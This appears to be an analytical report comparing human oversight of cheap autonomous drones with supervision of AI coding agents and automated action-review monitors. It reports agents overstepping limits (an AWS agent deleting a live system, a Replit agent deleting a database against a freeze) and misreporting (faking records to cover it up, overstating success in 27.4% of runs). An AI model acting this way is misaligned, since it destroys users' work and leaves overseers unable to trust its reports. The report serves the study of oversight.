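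The directive requires new reviews of a changed weapon only if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that they fall outside what officials approved before. Officials could therefore approve a range of uses, such as attacks on armoured vehicles in areas without civilian traffic, and let engineers update the software within that range. Each update would still need testing, for which the directive encourages the use of automated tools and simulation.

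An enemy can make a drone's approval out of date without any change to the drone. When Russian crews began painting zebra stripes on their vehicles, they changed the countermeasures that the same software had to deal with. Someone then has to decide whether the earlier approval still holds. The soldiers who first notice the stripes are probably busy fighting and have little reason to stop flying while officials in Washington decide.

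A design review also differs in cost from a human check on each attack, because one review covers every copy. Suppose, using two invented figures, that a review costs $5 million and prevents a fault that would have made 0.1% of attacks wrong. As in the first section, each drone attacks once and a wrong attack does $5 million of harm.

| Drones launched before the design changes | Cost of the review per drone | Wrong attacks prevented | Harm prevented |
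|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $500,000 | 0.01 | $50,000 |
| 2,000 | $2,500 | 2 | $10 million |
| 100,000 | $50 | 100 | $500 million |

The review is worth its cost once the force launches 1,000 drones of the same design, whether each drone costs $500 or $500,000. Buying in bulk therefore strengthens the case for reviewing the design, even though it makes checking each attack harder. Frequent design changes weaken the case because each review then covers fewer drones. A lack of accountability also weakens it. A force that expects to answer for only a hundredth of the harm would need to launch 100,000 drones before the review was worth the cost to the force.

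A design review is good at finding a fault that every copy shares, which a pilot watching one drone may never notice. It does not help with facts that emerge during the attack, like the church steeple in Kosovo.

Under the directive, reviewers must reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives, which "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". Allowing some risk is reasonable, since any weapon can fail, but the directive does not define an acceptable level. None of its listed checks covers how many copies a service plans to buy. An error rate that seems tolerable for ten aircraft could cause hundreds of wrong attacks when the same software runs on 100,000 drones.

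### Buying cheap drones in bulk

Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary who approved the 2023 directive, announced the Replicator programme that August. It aimed to field thousands of attritable autonomous systems within two years. "Autonomous" can mean that a machine navigates by itself, so the programme could meet this aim without producing weapons that choose targets.

Hegseth's July 2025 memorandum classified small drones as consumables but was more cautious about autonomy. By March 2026, US forces had used the $35,000 LUCAS drone in combat. A drone of this kind is semi-autonomous if a person chooses the coordinates it flies to, and it then needs no senior review, however many the Pentagon buys.

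On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new command to speed up the adoption of drones and other robots across the armed forces. He said the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A team called Project Agincourt will prepare the command. The team is named after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen defeated a larger French army, a victory Hegseth compared to cheap drones beating expensive weapons.

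The command does not exist yet. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the project's leaders want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and plan to send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January. They need Congress to authorise the command, but wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if it does not. The command's approved mission, set out in their memo of 30 November, includes "winning the cost exchange".

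The cost exchange compares what an attack costs the attacker with what it costs the defender. A defender who has to fire a $1 million missile at each $35,000 LUCAS drone spends nearly 29 times as much as the attacker, even if every drone is shot down. The measure is sensible in a long war, but it leaves out harm to civilians. A LUCAS that hits a clinic costs the attacker $35,000, the same as one that hits a radar. Of the terms in the break-even condition for supervision, the cost exchange includes *k*, the price of the machine, but not *h*, the harm of a wrong attack. A command that judges itself mainly by the cost exchange will therefore undervalue human checks.

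The mission statement does not override the directive, though. Outside the exempt uses, combatant commanders need approval from senior officials in Washington to modify a weapon so that it chooses its own targets, and the same rule would bind the new command. Hegseth's plan to move decisions and money closer to frontline units could conflict with this rule, because a unit that can buy and adapt its own drones may also be able to load software that selects targets.

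### An order to rewrite the directive

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and required a review every year afterwards. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), a statement by the privacy group EPIC, dates the order to 5 June, which put the deadline at 3 September. As of early December, the 2023 text was apparently still the latest public version. If officials have changed the directive without publishing the new text, they must still tell the defence committees.

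An annual review would clearly improve on the gap of just over ten years between the 2012 and 2023 versions of the directive, but Ukrainian drones can go through several generations in a year. Between reviews, officials will still have to interpret whether earlier approvals cover the changes.

NSPM-11 gives few details about what the new directive should contain. It requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results "and take corrective action as needed". If this were applied strictly to every weapon in flight, it would rule out a drone that loses its link and then searches for a target. But "as needed" allows a looser interpretation, in which commanders watch the results of a whole group of drones and correct the software before the next launch.

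The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads responsible for keeping AI use within the law. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that this places accountability in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. EPIC accuses the administration of giving "lip service" to civil liberties.

The order also limits suppliers' influence. Companies must not be able to disable or materially change an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI* highlights an instruction to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policies. Many people see that instruction as a response to the AI company Anthropic. According to the Lieber Institute, the Pentagon had resisted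 contract terms that would restrict fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and had insisted on access for "any lawful use".

The government has a good reason not to let a supplier switch off a weapon in wartime. But contract terms were one of the few ways for anyone outside the armed forces to insist on a human in the loop. Without them, more depends on the law and on commanders' willingness to hold one another responsible.

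### Why the duties do not shrink with the price

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, has three main rules for attacks. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify targets and reduce civilian harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which monitors and promotes this law, holds that any use of force must comply with all three rules, with or without AI.

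None of these tests depends on the weapon's price. People near a target are in the same danger from a $500 drone as from an expensive missile with the same warhead. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), a draft that governments discussed in Geneva, affirms that the law applies "regardless of the technology used" and imposes duties on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". The draft does not mention price, but it would be odd if a commander owed civilians less care because the drone was cheap.

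A commander who has cheap drones may even have to take more precautions. Lawyers usually take "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances, considering both humanitarian and military needs. The crew of an aircraft under fire may be unable to circle for a second look, but a force with thousands of cheap drones can risk sending another $500 drone to check.

That force may reply that it has enough drones but too few operators to check 100 targets at once. This is sometimes true, but the force chose to have the drones arrive together, and precaution also applies to the choice of weapons and methods. If it could space out the drones and still achieve much the same result, it can't treat the lack of time as unavoidable. The argument is stronger when only a mass attack can get through the defences, but even then the force could send the drones after targets that are hard to confuse with civilian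 ones.

The law does not set a permitted error rate, and an honest mistake is not automatically a violation. But each attack must be lawful by itself, so 99 accurate strikes on tanks do not excuse a reckless strike on a market. These rules are harder to apply when weapons are used in large numbers, because a commander who knows the software's error rate can predict roughly how many wrong strikes a thousand launches will cause, but not which ones. The more confidently the commander can predict this, the less convincing it is to call each wrong strike an accident.

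### Whether to write new rules

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) accepts that autonomous weapons are already used against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians. It warns that looser limits on where they are used and what they target, together with swarms and AI, could erode existing protections.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) proposes two additional rules. States would ban autonomous weapons that target people, and would limit the rest to attacking "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, military radars and warships. Other objects can gain or lose their military status. A civilian bus carrying soldiers may be a lawful target, but it becomes civilian again once they get off and it returns to its normal use, and no one can update a drone that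 has no communications link.

The ICRC also finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a serious risk of breaking the law, because soldiers may be wounded or trying to surrender. It worries about police forces and armed groups acquiring such weapons, which low prices make more likely.

The ICRC's rules would let the Harpy attack radars and let interceptors attack Shaheds, but they would forbid quadcopters like Ukraine's Terminators from hunting soldiers. The grid-search drones are a harder case because a lorry built for an army may be military by nature, while a requisitioned civilian lorry is a target only because of its current use, and the two can look alike from above. Under a strict reading, Ukraine would lose much of the military benefit of hunting supply lorries without an operator, which helps explain why states at war resist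 such limits.

The United States opposes any fixed standard of human control. In March 2026 its delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The Lieber Institute summarises three American arguments: existing law already requires human judgment where it matters, fixed standards would hold back forces whose enemies ignore them, and people remain accountable anyway. A US government paper from 2018 argued that automated targeting can make attacks more accurate and reduce harm to civilians.

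The United States is right that one standard will not suit every weapon. A gun that shoots down incoming drones has seconds to act, and it usually threatens fewer civilians than a loitering munition over a city. But a flexible standard lets each military decide how much human judgment to require, and a military saves money and labour by requiring less.

The Lieber Institute illustrates the danger with Lavender, an Israeli AI system that proposed people as targets in Gaza. Operators reportedly spent as little as 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, although the system was wrong about 10% of the time. At that speed, one person could review 10,000 names in about 56 hours, and about 1,000 of them would be wrong. Two minutes per name would take 333 hours, about a week's work for eight people, so a shortage of staff hardly explains the haste.

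Lavender is also a problem for treaty supporters, because a person approved every target. An army could meet a bare requirement for human control the same way. The ICRC therefore wanted the Geneva draft to keep the detailed measures for human judgment and control, along with requirements for realistic testing.

Russia also opposes new binding rules. Like the United States, it argues that existing law is sufficient, according to a Reuters report carried by Al-Monitor (2026). But the United States has published a detailed policy on autonomous weapons, so outsiders can compare its practice with its rules. That comparison is harder to make for Russia, which removed the V2U's modem without explaining what would replace the operator's judgment.

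### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties that bans or restricts particular weapons. The CCW works by consensus, so any party can block a decision.

In September 2026 its expert group adopted a report meant to prepare for negotiations. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment. The United States had refused the words "human control" six months earlier but seems to have accepted them in this nonbinding report. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States for weakening the text.

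Support for a treaty was growing. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 parties to the CCW, or about 55% of its members. By the middle of the November conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had raised its count of states supporting a binding instrument to 98 (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Both organisations campaign for a treaty, and supporting a binding instrument is slightly different from supporting negotiations now, so the two numbers may exaggerate the growth. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed starting negotiations.

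*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal grew weaker over the five-day conference. Russia first delayed the meeting by blocking the agenda. Delegates then revised the text several times, mostly in private.

| Time | Proposed wording |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" offered as an alternative to "negotiate" |
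| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

By 2:00 on Saturday, supporters had already given up the guarantee of a binding result. Russia still reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors. In his account of the last hours, he names only Russia as refusing these words, but he holds both Russia and the United States responsible for weakening the text.

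The Associated Press reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) that states agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could be seen as either progress or a shortfall. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

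The agreement keeps Russia and the United States in the talks. A treaty without them would not cover some of the most active developers of these weapons. But the agreement also lets either country block the outcome in 2028. By then, a drone design updated every three months will have gone through about eight more versions.

Even a strong treaty would be hard to enforce. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone can look the same whether a person or its software selects the target, as Kallenborn pointed out about the Kargu-2. An army could keep its drones under human control in peacetime and load different software when a war begins. Rules on where forces may use such drones and what records they must keep of each attack would probably be easier to check than a ban on software that selects targets.

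Løvold argues that states serious about binding rules will now have to pursue them outside the CCW. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did so in the 1990s and concluded a treaty in 1997. Russia and the United States never joined it, and in recent years some European members have withdrawn because of threats from Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons made in the same way could set a standard for its members and put some pressure on other states, but members might also withdraw if they felt threatened by a neighbour that had not signed.

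## AI agents, 2023 to 2026: from approving each action to supervising many copies

The Pentagon requires senior officials to review most drones that choose their own targets. The rules for AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps with little human input, are usually much looser. The company that makes the agent sets a default, which the user can change. Like an FPV drone, an agent is expendable, because a user can stop it and start another copy, but the files, databases and accounts it works on may be impossible to replace.

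### What the user approves

A chatbot only writes replies, while an agent also acts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools for taking actions, such as running code or sending messages. If a user asks an agent to fix a fault in a website, the model might first request a file. An ordinary program opens the file and passes its contents to the model, which then requests another action. The cycle repeats until the model reports that the work is finished or sends the user a question.

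Because the program carries out every request, it can hold one back until the user agrees. The user sees the proposed action, such as a command to delete a folder, and presses a key to allow or refuse it. To judge the command properly, the user has to know what it does, what the folder contains and why the agent proposed deleting it.

Waiting for approval usually does less damage to an AI agent's work than to a drone's mission, because a drone may lose its target while an agent can often wait for hours and lose only time. Human involvement can also improve the work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites research in which agents that people could guide performed better than fully autonomous ones. The mission term in the break-even condition, *v*·Δq, is therefore more likely to favour a human check on an agent than on a jammed drone. But the user has to stay available,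 because an agent that asks for permission after its user goes to bed does nothing until morning.

### From prompts to automatic approval

Auto-GPT, an early agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 model, stopped after each action for the user's authorisation. According to the April 2023 instructions in Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, users typed "y" to authorise one command, or "y" and a number to authorise a series. Authorising ten commands in advance was riskier than approving ten drone targets together, because the model had not yet written the commands. Auto-GPT also had a "continuous mode" that needed no authorisation. The instructions advised against using it and warned that the agent might "carry out actions you would not usually authorize".

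Later agents let users approve a whole class of actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a mode in which it can edit files in the user's working folder without asking, and the user reviews the changes afterwards. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session, according to the company's *Running Codex safely*.

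In 2026 both companies began using a second AI model to approve actions in the user's place.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | Auto-GPT asks the user to authorise each command or series of commands |
| By April 2026 | Anthropic previews "auto mode", in which a second model reviews Claude Code's actions |
| April 2026 | OpenAI releases a similar feature, Auto-review, for Codex |
| May 2026 | Anthropic adds a screen for managing many Claude Code sessions at once |
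| 14 August 2026 | Auto mode becomes the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans |
| By November 2026 | Auto mode is the default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan |

Auto mode began as a preview for team customers, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Some customers still start with manual approval, including organisations with special settings for US health data. Administrators can also turn auto mode off.

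Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three levels of permission. Claude Code can always read and search files. It can also edit files inside the project, because the user can review and undo those edits. The second model checks most other actions, such as running commands and fetching web pages. It first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it flagged. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program prompts the user.

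Codex runs most actions in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what the agent can reach. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an example of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The other 720 needed review, and each would have interrupted someone under manual approval. Instead, a reviewing model approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of the seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

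### One person and many agents

People who run several agents have less time for each approval. Anthropic's *Agent view in Claude Code* describes a screen that lists every session and shows which are working, finished or waiting for the user. The user can start several tasks, leave them in the background and return when one needs attention. Sébastien's *Claude Code Agent View* dates the screen's release to 11 May 2026.

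Other features remove the need to start each agent by hand. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* describes how Claude can coordinate a group of agents for the user. In the largest arrangement, a script directs dozens to hundreds of agents per run, according to the guide *Dynamic Workflows (Claude Code)*.

OpenAI's example shows roughly how much work manual approval would take at that scale. If 100 agents each took 100 actions and 7.2% needed approval, the user would face 720 requests. Glancing at each for five seconds would take an hour. Examining each for a minute would take 12 hours, which could be much longer than the agents needed to do the work.

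Agents also work for longer without interruption. Anthropic found that the longest 0.1% of work stretches in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Longer stretches raise fan-out, the number of agents one person can supervise, but leave more to check at the end. The typical stretch still lasted only about 45 seconds, so most people were not yet using Claude Code for such long stretches.

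### When checking costs more than the work

The price of running an agent depends heavily on the model and the task, but checking its work can become most of the total cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that a skilled reviewer costs $120 an hour and needs 30 minutes to check a finished piece of software. The check then costs $60, which is more than half the total if the agent costs less than $60 to run.

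| Who does the work | Cost of the work | Cost of the check | Check's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person, in eight hours | $960 | $60 | 6% |
| An agent, for $60 | $60 | $60 | 50% |
| An agent, for $6 | $6 | $60 | 91% |
| An agent, for $0.60 | $0.60 | $60 | 99% |

The reviewer's share of the total cost rises as agents get cheaper, just as an FPV crew's pay became a larger share of the cost of each sortie as drones got cheaper. Once an agent costs $6, making it ten times cheaper cuts the total by only 8%, while halving the review time cuts it by 45%. A manager who wants to save money will therefore look for savings in review first.

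In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build an economic theory on the difference between the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing gets cheaper, and the cost of verifying the result, which depends on human time and experience. They think this difference explains why people first adopted AI for chat, images and short pieces of code, which they could check in seconds. The danger comes from work that agents can do cheaply but people cannot afford to verify, which they call the "Runaway Risk Zone".

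A company may profit from using unchecked work even when society would be better off if it paid for the check. Suppose a $60 review prevents an average of $100 in harm, but $90 of that would fall on customers or strangers. The company would be spending $60 to avoid $10 in losses, so it has a financial reason to skip the review. A commander who expects to answer for only a hundredth of the harm from a wrong strike also has an incentive to skip review.

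Catalini and colleagues also expect skilled reviewers to become scarcer. People learn to judge work by doing simpler versions of it, and agents are taking over many of those simpler tasks. Catalini and colleagues cite research finding a 16% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. This is evidence of fewer beginners, but it is too early to know whether a shortage of competent reviewers will follow.

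The theory is weaker where software can do the checking. A programmer can run automatic tests on new code in minutes, and Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to test compared with work in law, medicine or finance. Catalini and colleagues accept that better tools can make human review cheaper, but they are much more doubtful about using AI to verify AI, because both models may have the same blind spots. Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless use AI to approve agents' actions. Since August 2026, Anthropic has not charged subscribers on its individual and team plans for this automatic check, while checking actions themselves still takes up their time.

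### What people approve

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic earlier reported 93%, and it sees both figures as a sign of approval fatigue. A high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue by itself, since most requests are harmless. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of them.

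Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work. They may pay more attention to a plan, which arrives once and describes the whole job, than to each command in a long series. But users can reject a safe plan because it would produce the wrong feature, so the rejection rates for plans and commands don't measure the same thing.

In a more informative experiment by Anthropic, a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The command did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated check.

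| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, the automated check caught 89%, and the two together would have caught 89.6%. The testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous and would do $50,000 of damage. The expected harm is then $5 per request, and a user as attentive as the testers would prevent $0.68 of it. If the user's time costs $120 an hour, a five-second glance costs $0.17 and is worth it. But if the automated check has already approved the request, the glance prevents only about $0.03 of expected harm, which is less than it costs.

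A more careful user could do better, but even a perfect one could catch only the 11% that the automated check misses. That is worth $0.55 per request, while a minute of careful reading costs $2. If a dangerous request would do $500,000 of damage instead, perfect review would be worth $5.50 per request, which is more than the reading costs. Careful human review therefore makes most sense for a small number of actions with serious consequences.

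The testers probably did worse than people protecting their own work would have, because they had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, although they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic was also making the case for its new default. In an earlier Anthropic test, the automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic conceded that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who had been reviewing every action carefully.

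Records of real sessions support the experiment's finding, but less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. Users had also chosen their own settings, and those who expected trouble may have preferred manual approval, which would make it look worse than it is.

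Many users had stopped approving each action well before Anthropic changed the default. By the summer of 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. Trębacz and colleagues argue that frequent permission requests reduce security because frustrated users choose looser settings or approve commands they do not understand. Having fewer requests to approve also seems to help people get more done. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more code changes, although keener users may have been the first to adopt it.

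### From approving to watching

People who stop approving every action may still be supervising. In its February study, Anthropic found that new Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

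Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving actions to monitoring them, or from being in the loop to being on it. That is plausible, since users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. However, experienced users may instead interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, in which more goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the increase, saying that experienced users do not intervene much more often.

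The same study covered 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, which Anthropic treats as an upper limit because its classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Involvement fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for complex ones. About 8,000 of the actions (0.8%) appeared irreversible.

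Agents can also ask for human input themselves. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. Anthropic called such stops an important kind of oversight. But according to its current documentation, auto mode encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, so this setting, which spares users routine requests, may also remove some useful ones.

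*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the timing of human involvement matters more than the amount. In the experiment, 48 people used four oversight strategies to supervise agents on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not improve people's ability to intervene as much once a problematic action became visible. Whether people intervened depended partly on whether they recognised that a decision was needed.

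Planning seems to work mainly by preventing bad actions, which fits the finding that Claude Code users reject plans far more often than individual commands. But a plan helps only if the agent follows it. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they supervised agents before, during and after the work. Some treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

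*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) treats auditing finished work, monitoring work in progress and steering the agent as separate oversight practices. Someone who is good at one may be poor at another. For example, a developer can spot faulty code afterwards and still miss that the agent is about to delete the database.

### Does supervision wear people down?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". It builds on a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an irony of automation in which operators get less practice and know less about what is happening as the system becomes able to do more. They are then least prepared when the system fails and they have to take over.

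A user supervising an AI agent has to follow its plan, reasoning, actions and results, which appear faster than anyone can read them. The user is also trying to get a job done and may welcome any answer that lets the agent continue. Over months, someone who leaves the work to agents may lose the skill needed to judge it, and a beginner may never acquire that skill.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. AI companies can use people's approvals to train models. If tired users approve output that sounds confident and is easy to skim, training may lead models to produce more of it, which would make mistakes even harder for later users to notice.

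The evidence for fatigue within a session is fairly good, since the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment is what approval fatigue would produce. The evidence for lasting damage to skills is weaker, at least for people who supervise agents. Mitchell and colleagues draw on studies of other automated systems and on early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who used AI to write essays. The distinction matters because a break can relieve fatigue, but a reviewer who no longer understands the code needs retraining.

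Their paper answers three objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise while the work is under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as quickly as agents change. The higher interruption rate among experienced Claude Code users suggests that people do adapt somewhat, but their interruptions are not necessarily better.

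Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that better explanations and records will solve the problem, but they point out that explanations can be wrong and can make people trust the agent too much. Better software also does not shorten a reviewer's shift or change a manager's targets.

The most ambitious objection is that AI systems will become so well aligned with human intentions that they won't need oversight. Mitchell and colleagues consider this unproven and note that safety rules require oversight now. They add that if alignment depends on human ratings, it also depends on the raters paying attention. This reply is strong against removing oversight today, but weaker against the claim that agents will need less of it in future.

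Their proposed remedies include asking reviewers to record their own view before seeing the agent's, grouping related actions into one review, and planting known errors to check whether reviewers are still alert. Anthropic's experiment used a method much like planting errors. Employers could also rotate reviewers, give them regular work without AI, and avoid choosing people who benefit from approving the output.

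Some of these remedies make supervision more expensive. If a reviewer spends one day in five working without AI, each hour of actual review costs up to 25% more. The increase is smaller if that day's work is useful, but a company under pressure to cut review costs may still see the day as lost time.

### What agents have destroyed

In December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, was assigned a routine bug fix. It instead deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) treats this as harm caused after deployment by an agent working as designed. The paper's summary of the case omits what approval the agent needed, so the case is better evidence of how much damage an agent can do than of whether a human check failed.

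Anthropic keeps an internal log of similar mistakes. In one case, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches, which are separate lines of work on a program, from a shared server. In an example based on the log, a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches". The user has approved the goal but may mean only the copies on their own computer, so approving a vague instruction is a poor substitute for approving a specific deletion.

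In August 2026, Anthropic reported a near miss that illustrates how approval worked in auto mode. During a long session, an agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster. It had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of specialised chips. The automated check flagged the commands before they ran. A person approving each action might have caught them too, but the testers' results make that doubtful so late in the session.

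Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. If only 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as in its February sample, a person supervising 10,000 actions would need to check about 80. At a minute each, that would take 80 minutes, compared with 12 hours for OpenAI's 720. The time saved depends on software correctly identifying which 80 to show.

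## How much risk to accept from cheaply copied AI agents

Checking 80 irreversible actions and leaving the other 9,920 unchecked makes sense only if mistakes among the 9,920 are tolerable, and often they are. An agent's failed attempt may cost less than a dollar and have no lasting effects, in which case the cheapest response is to try again.

### When to let an agent fail

In the break-even condition for supervision, *k* is the price of the machine or, for software, the cost of a wasted run. For example, suppose an agent costs $0.60 a run and completes a programming task correctly one time in five. If automatic tests can distinguish a correct program from a faulty one, the agent needs five runs on average, or $3 of computing. The $60 human review from the previous section would cost 20 times as much, so paying a person to prevent failed runs would waste money.

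This reasoning holds only if the agents run in a disposable test environment and the tests, not the agents, determine when the work is finished. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models and found that agents overstated their success in 27.4% of runs, even in environments with no added hazards.

If the same agent has access to live systems, and each run has a 0.1% chance of an action that does $50,000 of damage, then each run adds $50 of expected harm. Five runs add $250, more than 80 times the cost of the computing. Retrying was the right response in the test environment, but on live systems each retry risks more damage.

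The 0.1% figure is invented and may be too low. In the same tests, agents caused collateral damage in 1.5% of runs without hazards and in 20% of runs that combined several hazards, such as planted instructions and failing tools. The researchers added those hazards to provoke mistakes, so 20% is not an estimate for ordinary use. But an agent that looks safe in tests without hazards can still be dangerous in an office where such problems occur.

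A test environment also has to contain an action's consequences, not just the files. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that restoring a local file does not take back a published release, and cancelling an agent's request does not remove data already copied elsewhere.

### How far the comparison with drones goes

| | Expendable drone | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the supervisor | Jamming can cut it | Usually reliable |
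| Record of what happened | Often none, unless another drone was filming | Software can log every action |
| Undoing a mistake | Impossible after a strike | Often possible |
| Built-in limit | Battery or fuel | None, unless someone sets one |
| Making 1,000 more | Takes factories and parts | Takes computing power |

The factors in the first three rows make agents cheaper to supervise. A company can cut off every copy at once by closing the account they use, but nobody can recall a V2U that has no modem. Developers can put an agent through the same situation thousands of times in a copy of the real system, without losing a machine each time.

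These advantages depend on preparation. The log has to come from the software around the agent, because the agent's own account may be false. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent from Replit that deleted a live database despite orders to freeze all changes, and faked about 4,000 records to cover this up.

Undoing a mistake takes preparation too. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested recovery with files, databases and web browsers, and found that it depended on whether the earlier state had been saved and on what had changed since. If customers place orders after an agent damages a database, restoring the earlier copy deletes those orders. The legal paper *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work at all against irreversible actions.

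The differences in the last two rows of the table make agents harder to supervise. A Perdix drone could fly for a little over 20 minutes, while an agent can work all night. A spending cap can limit how much agents run, but at $0.60 a run, a $600 cap still allows 1,000 runs. Agents also act faster than their users can read.

The copies also share one set of weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its behaviour), so a thousand of them will tend to make the same mistake in the same situation. Drones that choose their own targets have the same weakness. Piloted drones are less prone to it, because when one FPV pilot misjudges whether a blurred shape is a tank, another may get it right.

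### One fault in 1,000 copies

If 1,000 agents each have a 0.1% chance of doing something harmful on a given day, and their faults are independent, an average of one agent will do harm each day. If the agents instead share a single fault, all 1,000 will do harm on the same day, on average once every 1,000 days, and none will on the other days.

| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
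| Average number of harmful actions a day | 1 | 1 |
| Days with no harmful action | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of ten or more in a day | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Average over the worst 1% of days | 4.4 | 100 |

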